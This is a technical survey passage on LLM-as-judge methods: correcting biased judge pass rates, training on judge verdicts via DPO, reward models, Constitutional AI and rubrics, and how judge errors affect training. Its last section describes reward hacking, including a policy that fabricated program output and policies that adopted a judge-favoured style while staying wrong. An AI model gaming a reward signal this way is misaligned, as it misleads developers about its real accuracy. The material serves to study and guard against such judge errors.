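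The first equation multiplies θ by Youden's J, which is 0.6 for this judge. The pass rate runs from 30% for a model that is always wrong to 90% for one that is always right, so a real difference between two models shrinks to 60% of its size. The pass rate overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is higher. A pass rate under 30% or over 90% would give an accuracy below 0% or above 100%, which means that chance has distorted the sample or that the judge's error rates are different on these outputs.

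Dividing by J restores the true scale but also magnifies errors in the inputs. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated accuracy. If J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, so the scores cannot be corrected.

The same method works for scores. In place of the two error rates, the developer uses a table that shows, for each correct score, how often the judge gives each possible score. Inverting the table corrects the distribution of the judge's scores. A six-point scale needs a table of 36 entries, so the developer needs enough gold labels at every point on the scale to estimate the entries.

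### The interval and the number of gold labels

The corrected accuracy is uncertain because the developer has only a sample of the outputs and has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues combine these sources in one variance. With n judged outputs, m1 correct answers in the calibration set and m0 wrong ones, it is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

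The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Suppose the pass rate of 0.42 comes from 1,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. After small adjustments that Lee and colleagues add for limited samples, the interval around the 20% estimate runs from about 5% to 32%, which is the range that this judge and 200 gold labels can support.

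About 83% of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most of the model's answers are wrong. Running the judge on unlimited further outputs would narrow the margin only from 13 points to 12. More gold labels on wrong answers would narrow it further. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten correct and ten wrong answers, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would assign about 141 of the 200 labels here to wrong answers and 59 to correct ones. But the developer has to label an answer to learn whether it is correct, so the rule saves effort mainly where a stock of labelled answers already exists.

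It is easy to underestimate how many calibration examples are needed. Lee and colleagues say that, for a judge with these error rates, about 200 examples give an interval narrower than 0.1 when the pass rate is 0.3. But this judge passes 30% of answers when every answer is wrong, so the lower half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. Their figure also assumes an unlimited supply of judged outputs, and even then their published code gives a width of about 0.13 when the calibration examples are split equally. At a true accuracy of 20%, an interval 0.1 wide would take nearly 1,200 gold labels, split equally.

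A developer could get the same precision by labelling about 250 random outputs by hand, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can give a more precise estimate than using the same number of gold labels directly. At 90%, the correction is more precise only for models with accuracy between about 17% and 83%. For the judge in the example, with sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, it is never more precise.

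They also placed seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on this scale, using Chatbot Arena votes as the gold labels. None was good enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction removes bias. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration items, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, as it should, while an interval around the raw pass rate almost never did except at a few accuracies. The correction also adds noise, so whether it helps overall depends on how biased the judge was. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots in 100 trials, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never reproduced the full human ranking, and the corrected scores did so in 37 trials. With GPT-4.1, the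 raw scores reproduced it in 86 trials and the corrected scores in only 46. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too.

### Prediction-powered inference and constrained maximum likelihood

The formula can give a worse estimate than human labels alone because it doesn't use the share of the calibration set that is correct. If the set is a random sample of the outputs, that share is already an estimate of the accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses it. PPI takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between gold label and verdict on the labelled ones. If the judge approves 42% of the labelled outputs and people accept 20%, the difference is −22 points, so PPI subtracts 22 points from the pass rate.

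With a poor judge, the differences vary so much that this basic version can be less precise than the gold labels alone. An improved version, PPI++, takes a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain average of the gold labels, with the weight chosen to minimise the variance. With the best weight, adding the judge cannot make the estimate less precise. For the weak model, with 200 gold labels drawn at random and 1,000 further verdicts, the approximate margins are:

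| Method | 95% margin around 20% |
|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| Basic PPI | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.0 points |
| Correction formula | ±11 points |

Lee and colleagues point out that PPI needs the calibration set to have the same accuracy as the outputs under test. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier evaluation of a model that was 50% accurate. The judge would approve 60% of that model's answers, 10 points above its accuracy, so PPI would subtract only 10 points from the weak model's approval rate and estimate its accuracy at 32%. The correction formula would still give 20%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when the labels are a fresh random sample of the outputs under test, and the formula is useful when they are not.

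Shen, Balashankar and colleagues propose a third approach, constrained maximum likelihood, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). A labelled output is correct and approved with probability θ·q1, correct and rejected with probability θ(1 − q1), wrong and approved with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0), and wrong and rejected with probability (1 − θ)q0. For an unlabelled output, only the judge's verdict is known, and the probability is p for approval and 1 − p for rejection. Maximum likelihood finds the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed counts most probable.

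Shen and colleagues use the labelled outputs to calculate a 75% interval for each of the judge's error rates, and constrain the algorithm to search within those intervals. This constraint keeps the search from settling on implausible rates when there are few labels. It also introduces some bias, because a 75% interval will miss the true rate fairly often. PPI avoids bias in large samples, but its estimates have more variance.

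In their experiments, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when gold labels were scarce. PPI++ is probably the safer default for most evaluations because its interval doesn't depend on the constraints being right, but a developer with only a few dozen gold labels has more reason to consider the constrained method.

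### Sharing one calibration across models

Fiedler warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct its scores for every model it assesses. Although this would seem to save a lot of measurement, it can lead the developer to identify the wrong model as the better one.

Suppose two models are both 60% accurate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on each. It rejects 70% of the first model's mistakes but only 40% of the second's, which are more plausible. The pass rates are then 66% and 78%. If the developer corrects both with the error rates measured on the first model, the first comes out at 60%, which is right, and the second at (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%. The correction has widened a false gap of 12 points to 20. It divides the gap by J, which is 0.6 here, so a weaker judge would widen the gap more.

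Fiedler's measurements suggest that such mismatches are sometimes large. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 4's J was similar for both models, at 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. On biology questions, J was 0.18 and 0.53, as given above, and a comparison with shared calibration ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler also simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points better. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw pass rates.

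Where length or style sways the judge, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model, and an interval for the difference between models. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not share the calibration. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The check needs gold labels for every model, so it requires much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

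### How many gold labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how far a judge can reduce the number of gold labels needed for each model. The limit applies when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, no unbiased method can cut the number of gold labels by more than half, however many of the judge's verdicts it uses.

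If a model is 90% accurate, a rule that approves all its answers agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time. A judge that meets the condition agrees with them no more often than that rule does, so its verdicts unsurprisingly add little. The proof uses the correlation ρ between verdicts and gold labels. The best unbiased method makes each gold label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the condition holds.

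A judge that doesn't meet the condition may still save few gold labels. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with the gold labels on 74% of the weak model's answers, far above that model's accuracy of 20%. Even so, 1/(1 − ρ²) is only 1.3, so 200 gold labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 260 gold labels alone. On a model that is 80% accurate, the factor is 1.5. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

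The theorem covers only unbiased methods that treat the judge as a black box, which leaves out constrained maximum likelihood. It matters most where judging is about as hard as answering. A judge with a reference answer has an easier task than the model, and may be accurate enough to save far more than half the labels. But for a new model that outperforms its judge on open questions, a developer should expect to need at least half as many gold labels as an evaluation without a judge.

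### The limits of a corrected average

All these methods estimate how many outputs are correct, but not which ones. In the video study, the judge with one Yes verdict among its examples had a pass rate only 1.5 percentage points above the true rate, although 63 of its 200 verdicts were wrong (33 approvals and 30 rejections).

A correction could remove the 1.5 points, but it would leave all 63 errors in place. The formula uses only the total number of approvals, so it would give the same answer if the judge had approved a different 33 of the wrong answers. A developer can estimate from the error rates that about 28% of the approvals are wrong, and can refine that figure for groups such as long answers. Within a group, every approved answer still gets the same probability of being wrong. Known error rates can also help correct a training loss on average, but they do not correct individual labels.

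The developer could therefore publish an accurate corrected score from this judge, but a training file made from its 116 approvals would still contain 33 wrong answers.

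## Choosing how to train on verdicts

The 33 wrong answers among those 116 approvals would do more harm under some training methods than others. Some methods use a verdict only once, to decide whether an answer goes into the training file. Others turn every verdict into a number that sets the direction and size of an update to the model.

### Fine-tuning on approved outputs

The least direct method, usually called rejection sampling, uses a verdict only to decide whether the model will imitate an output. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a version in which the developer ranks several responses to each prompt and keeps the best one or few, instead of approving or rejecting each one. A judge can do the ranking.

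The loss for one response is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

L = −Σ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here a_t is the token at position t and s_t is everything before it, including the prompt. Minimising L makes each token of the response more likely. The verdict does not appear in the formula, so an answer the judge barely approved counts as much as one it approved with near certainty, and rejected answers have no effect.

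Training on the top-ranked response has a drawback on hard questions, because one response ranks first even when all of them are wrong. If each of eight sampled answers independently has a 20% chance of being correct, all eight will be wrong 17% of the time. Also requiring the judge's approval would help little with a judge that approves 30% of wrong answers. If its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of eight wrong answers 94% of the time.

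The rejected answers may also be worth keeping. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that adding only highly rated responses to the training data did not help their model, while training on pairs of better and worse responses did.

### Preference pairs

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is the standard way to train on such pairs. It trains a policy on a set of prompts x, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, without a separate reward model.

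Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while limiting drift from the starting model π_ref. The policy π that best meets this objective satisfies

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends only on the prompt and is very expensive to compute. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, though, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss made of probabilities that the two models can compute:

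L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β·log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

The first term inside σ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Each term acts as an implicit reward. Before training both are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

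Each pair's update has a weight of σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), which is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

When a judge supplies the labels, the weighting makes the judge's mistakes have more influence on the updates as the policy improves. Suppose the policy has learned to favour correct answers by an implicit reward gap of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12. A pair in which the judge preferred the wrong answer has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much, because the policy's correct ranking counts as an error.

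Developers can also build pairs from scores, but these pairs may not match the judge's direct choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University used DPO in a loop where one model both writes the responses and judges them.

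1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the judgments, and they kept those whose scores agreed with human rankings.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each new prompt, then scored each answer out of 5 for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. They averaged three scores per answer to reduce noise.
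3. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropped ties, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.
4. The new model repeated the scoring and training.

A separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, so the loop was not entirely self-contained.

With GPT-4 as evaluator, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the first round of DPO to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. The researchers also favoured the later models in their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts. But average answer length grew from 1,092 to 2,552, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the gain.

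The model also became a better judge. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before training on examples of judging and 78.7% afterwards. The two rounds of DPO then added only three points, raising agreement to 81.7%, so most of the improvement came from the judging examples, which were selected with human labels.

Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses that weakness by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a loop with a different kind of reward, the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. This rewards answers the model was already likely to give and involves no written verdict, so the results do not carry over directly to a model that reads an answer and scores it. With either kind of reward, training is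 unlikely to correct mistakes that the model doesn't recognise.

### A reward model fitted to the judge's preferences

The same pairs can train a reward model, as in RLHF. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the DPO loss with an explicit reward instead of the implicit one.

When the prompt tells a judge to answer "1" or "2" to pick the better response, the judge assigns a probability to each answer, and the reward model can learn those probabilities as *soft labels*. If the judge gives the first response a probability of 60%, the reward model fits that label best when it scores the first response 0.41 higher than the second, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. A *hard label* records only that the first response won, so training on it pushes the gap upward without limit.

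### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) combined fine-tuning on machine-written text with a reward model fitted to a judge's preferences, to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. Human guidance on harm came from 16 short principles and a few worked examples.

1. **Critique.** They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts that people had designed to elicit harmful answers. One asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. They then told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
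2. **Revision.** They told the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the hack. The model did this four times for each prompt, with a randomly drawn principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to preserve its helpfulness.
3. **Model preferences.** The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate model read both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its probabilities for the two answers became a soft label. The team fitted a reward model to 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
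4. **Reinforcement learning.** They trained the fine-tuned model to raise its score from the reward model.

A judge's verdict is used only in the third step. The critique guides the revision, but every revision goes into the training file regardless of quality. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference.

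Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated, and the trained models gave more extreme responses. The team got its best results by forcing these probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. This limited the target reward gap for any one comparison to 0.41, which reduced the effect of confident mistakes.

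Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm, and the models rarely dodged a question. However, the comparison favoured the new method because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question over evasive ones, while the human labels came from an earlier period when workers had often rewarded evasion. The result shows that AI labels can make a model less harmful, but it isn't clean evidence that they are better than human labels.

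### AI feedback compared with human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper first circulated in 2023, directly compared training on a judge model's preferences with training on human preferences. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of Google's model, and the judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest. The team ran the judge on each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted one reward model to the judge's preferences and another to the human preferences, trained a policy against each, and had people assess the policies' responses.

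| Human win rate | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the fine-tuned baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. On the harmless dialogue task, people rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline. Both trained models wrote longer responses, but they still beat the baseline after a correction for length.

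The judge didn't need to be larger than the policy. Lee, Phatale and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with an XS model as the judge, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 68% of the time. The drop from 71% was not statistically significant. Yet on pairs where human annotators were confident, the XS model agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the L model. A judge that is wrong on more than a third of clear cases can apparently still be useful for training, probably because a reward model fitted to thousands of labels averages out some of the errors.

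The models are old, the tasks are short, and the evaluators judged which responses they preferred or found harmless. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks with right and wrong answers, where a reader can like a fluent answer that is wrong.

### The judge's score as the reward

A developer can also leave out the reward model and have the judge score every response during reinforcement learning. In the version that Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested, the prompt asks the judge for a rating from 1 to 10. The score is the average rating, weighted by the judge's probability for each:

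s(x, y) = Σ i·P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the probability-weighted average score is 7.1. Rescaled so that 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, it is about 0.36. The training algorithm compares this reward with a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual reward on such a prompt. It then makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

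Direct scoring worked better than distilling the judge into a reward model. With the XS model as judge in both cases, the policy trained with direct scoring beat the fine-tuned baseline on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model, and won 60% of head-to-head comparisons between the two. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint (saved copy of the model) as the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time.

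Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information and also becomes stale. It learns from responses that the initial policy wrote, so it becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's responses. The two methods also prompted the judge differently, one for ratings and the other for comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

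The judge may itself have been trained with reinforcement learning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant approach, in which a judge writes out its reasoning and earns a reward of 1 if its final choice matches a gold preference label and 0 otherwise. This works well when the deciding criterion is clear, as in mathematics, but it gives the judge little guidance on which criteria to apply to subjective tasks. Adding the annotators' written reasons to the training improved judges by 2 to 9 percentage points on the subjective categories tested.

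Sometimes the judge's own training labels are proxies too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each response, then trains the judge on their median verdict for each criterion. The median removes an error made by one model, but not one made by most of them.

### When the judge could write the answers

A strong judge model may be more useful for writing training answers than for judging them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open-source recipes first fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then used the stronger GPT-4 to judge its responses. The improvement from the second step might have come from using a stronger model, rather than from using it as a judge.

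The test used a fixed set of prompts to train open models from several families, including Llama and Mistral. One version learned from GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. A second learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and, through DPO, from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. A third learned by imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

AI feedback generally raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points compared with training a model to imitate GPT-3.5, though the gain was much smaller for Llama 7B. But training a model to imitate GPT-4 matched or beat AI feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and judged, the feedback step added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. The evaluation should have favoured AI feedback, because the model that supplied the preferences also scored the results.

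Sharma, Keh and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better average quality than learning from preferences over the student's responses, because the student produced almost no good responses to reinforce. Training on a judge's approvals has the same limit when the judge can only choose among responses the policy writes.

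The base model mattered as well. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when it learned from preferences over its own responses and 68.5% with preferences over Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% and 47.6%. Some models are apparently better at learning from preferences, regardless of which model wrote the responses.

Google's main comparisons don't refute this account, because they did not include a policy trained on PaLM 2 L's own answers. The summarisation baseline had also learned from Reddit users' summaries, which may have been poor training examples. Evaluators preferred the AI-feedback summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time. The helpful-dialogue experiment is harder to reconcile with this account, because a model improved with its own checkpoint as the judge, without a stronger model.

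The critical evaluation covers one round of DPO on a fixed set of pairs. A run that keeps sampling from an improving policy may find better responses to reinforce. The evaluation's conclusion also depends on having a stronger model to copy, which a developer training the most capable model available doesn't have. For other developers, fine-tuning on the judge's own answers is a cheap experiment to run first. If it works as well as training on the verdicts, the verdicts are unnecessary. It may even cost less per prompt, since a judge has to read two long responses to compare them.

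### Rewards built from a written list of criteria

A rubric fixes the judge's criteria in advance, which a single overall score does not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers use rubrics to supplement the rewards on tasks with checkable answers, and to provide the reward on tasks such as creative writing, where answers can't be checked.

People or models can write the rubric. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) specify 7 to 20 items per question, each in one of four categories. Essential items have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Pitfalls, which are common mistakes, have a weight of −1 or −2. For a question about detecting stones in the ureter, an essential item requires the answer to name a particular kind of CT scan as the most sensitive test.

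The judge then decides whether the response meets each item, and a formula combines the decisions. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a weighted average:

s(x, y) = Σ w_k·a_k / Σ w_k

Here a_k is 1 if the response meets item k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the item's weight. The formula requires positive weights, so pitfalls would need separate treatment.

Suppose the rubric has three items: naming the right scan (weight 5), explaining what it detects (3) and stating a final answer (1). A response that names the scan and states an answer, but explains nothing, scores 6/9 (0.67). One that recommends the wrong test but meets the other two items scores 4/9 (0.44). Under the instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a response is invalid if it misses an essential item, but a weighted average still gives the wrong-test response nearly half the reward. If the policy's other attempts score lower, training will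 reinforce that response. A developer can avoid this by setting the whole score to 0 when a response misses an essential item.

Evidence that rubrics improve on a single verdict is fairly good but narrow so far. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) had a model synthesise a reference answer to each health question, then compared three rewards: a judge's verdict on whether a response matched the reference, a rubric the model derived from the reference, and a rubric written by physicians. The model's rubrics beat the plain verdict for all three policies tested and did about as well as the physicians' rubrics for two of them. Reinforcement learning with the model's rubrics also beat fine-tuning on the synthesised answers, by 0.38 to 0.28 for a Llama model. However, the verdict was a crude yes-or-no match with a machine-written answer, and a more careful score might have narrowed the gap.

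The judge can also compare responses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models with pairwise rewards and a curriculum, without human preference data or a stronger teacher. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time. The method also did better on health questions than one that wrote a separate rubric for each prompt.

Rubrics require more work from the judge, but the cost is trivial on a small run. In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash checked an average of 7.44 criteria on each of about 320 training prompts, and five passes through the prompts cost about $12 in judge fees. The average training score, which the training was meant to raise, rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Training with a rubric also depends heavily on the judge that applies it, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026)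 points out.

### What developers disclose

Published model reports show that companies train commercial models on judge rewards, usually alongside other kinds of reward. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage with three sources of reward. Rules score the tasks that a program can check. For other tasks with a reference answer, an earlier Qwen model scores the response against the reference. For tasks without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the response. The judge is therefore used for the easier task of comparing a response with a known answer, while scoring open-ended quality still depends on human labels.

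In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* report (2025), the model judges its own responses to subjective tasks by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, and others are meant to discourage reward hacking. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers while the policy trained, to tie its subjective verdicts to some objective evidence. Skill at recognising correct answers may not carry over fully to matters of taste.

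Research papers from 2026 treat training on a judge's verdicts as routine. Hong and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, describe training models to judge, both for evaluation and as reward models, as "a core building block of modern post-training". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi, that developers may want to reward style, consistency and length as well as correctness. A program can measure length, but style usually needs a judge or a reward model.

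### Cost, information and exposure to error

| Method | When the judge works | What training keeps from the verdict | How judge errors do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on approved outputs | Before training, once per candidate | Whether the output passed | The policy imitates each wrong answer that passed |
| DPO on preference pairs | Before training, once per pair | Which response won | Mislabelled pairs gain weight as the policy improves |
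| Reward model | Before reinforcement learning, once per pair | Which response won, and by how much if the labels are soft | The reward model copies the judge's errors, adds its own and becomes stale |
| Judge's score as reward | Throughout training, on every response | The full score | The policy can learn to exploit the errors |
| Rubric score as reward | Throughout training, on every criterion of every response | A decision on each criterion, merged into one number | Bad criteria or weights add to the judge's errors |

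For the first three methods, the judge's cost depends on the size of the dataset, so a developer can afford a large judge, several criteria or repeated verdicts. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that labelling with their largest model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation. When the judge supplies the reward directly, the cost grows with every response the policy generates, which is a reason to use a smaller and probably less accurate judge.

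More detailed labels are useful only if the detail is accurate. In Constitutional AI, soft labels helped when the judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and the team deliberately discarded most of the detail when they were not. A developer can use a calibration set to check whether the judge is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

The fixed datasets also let a developer who is unsure of the judge check its verdicts before training begins. People can label a sample of the approved answers or preference pairs, and the developer can discard the batch if too many are wrong. When the judge scores responses during training, the outputs that most need checking appear only after the policy has started learning from the judge's scores.

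## Telling random errors from systematic ones, and correcting with human labels

A judge can make many mistakes and still train a policy in the right direction, as long as the mistakes depend on nothing about an answer except whether it is correct. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-approval rate of 0.3, and reward each approval with 1 and each rejection with 0. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

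FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c = 0.3 + 0.6c

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity and FPR, the false positive rate, is the false-approval rate.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms sample several answers to one question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average, so the constant 0.3 drops out. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly half the time. The average reward is 0.6, so correct answers earn 0.3 more than average and wrong ones 0.3 less. With a perfect judge, each gap would be 0.5. The judge's errors therefore shrink the learning signal to 60% of its full size but don't change its direction. This 60% is Youden's J, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that J determines both the size and the sign of the signal. When J is 0, the policy learns nothing about correctness from the verdicts, and when J is negative, the judge rewards wrong answers more than correct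 ones.

Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with errors deliberately injected into the test results. With 5% false approvals and 5% false rejections, the model's best average test reward was 0.892. With 30% false approvals, it was 0.905 when false rejections were 5% and 0.893 when they were 15%, so error rates like those of the example judge did no visible harm. The reward fell to 0.851 when both rates were 40%, and to 0.781 when both were 50%, where J is 0. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

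*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, brings together the limits of this tolerance. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy. At the same J, false approvals do more damage than false rejections.

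### When a wrong answer earns more than a correct one

Now suppose the judge approves 95% of wrong answers written in one style, such as with confident headings and a closing checklist. A wrong answer in that style earns 0.95 on average, more than the 0.9 that a correct answer in a plain style still earns, so training that compares the two makes the wrong one more likely.

The judge's overall error rates may not reveal that it favours a particular style. Suppose it approves 95% of wrong answers in that style and about 27% of other wrong answers. If only 5% of wrong answers are initially in the favoured style, the overall false-approval rate is about 30%, but it rises towards 95% as the policy adopts the style. If the judge also approves 95% of correct answers in that style, correctness no longer affects the reward once every answer uses it.

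In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checker's error random if, given whether the answer is correct, it doesn't depend on the question or on anything else about the answer, and systematic if it does. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the right answer, and built different kinds of error into the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false rejections did too, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

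Systematic false approvals were worse. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 64.3% when the checker approved any answer containing the word "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it approved any answer containing "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. In the "python" run, it wrote code and made up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637.

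Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded behaviour appears at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. A common behaviour that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse. One that accompanies correct answers usually stops progress early, because the model soon earns full reward whether or not it solves the problem. A rare behaviour that accompanies wrong answers may disappear before it does harm.

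The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict how accurate the trained models would be. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value. Making it accept errors in only one direction reduced its false approvals, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Measuring errors by group

A developer can check for this problem by measuring sensitivity and the false-approval rate separately by style, length, topic and source model. The warning sign is a false-approval rate in one group that exceeds the sensitivity in another, when the policy can move between the two. In the example, the judge approves 95% of wrong answers in the favoured style and 90% of correct answers in the plain style.

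Style and length are the most dangerous features because the policy controls them. The prompt usually fixes the topic, so the policy can't switch from chemistry to history because the judge is more lenient on history. Topic still affects how much the policy learns. Given the gap in J that Fiedler measured on Gemma 3's answers, the signal would be less than a third as strong for biology as for mathematics. Because error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

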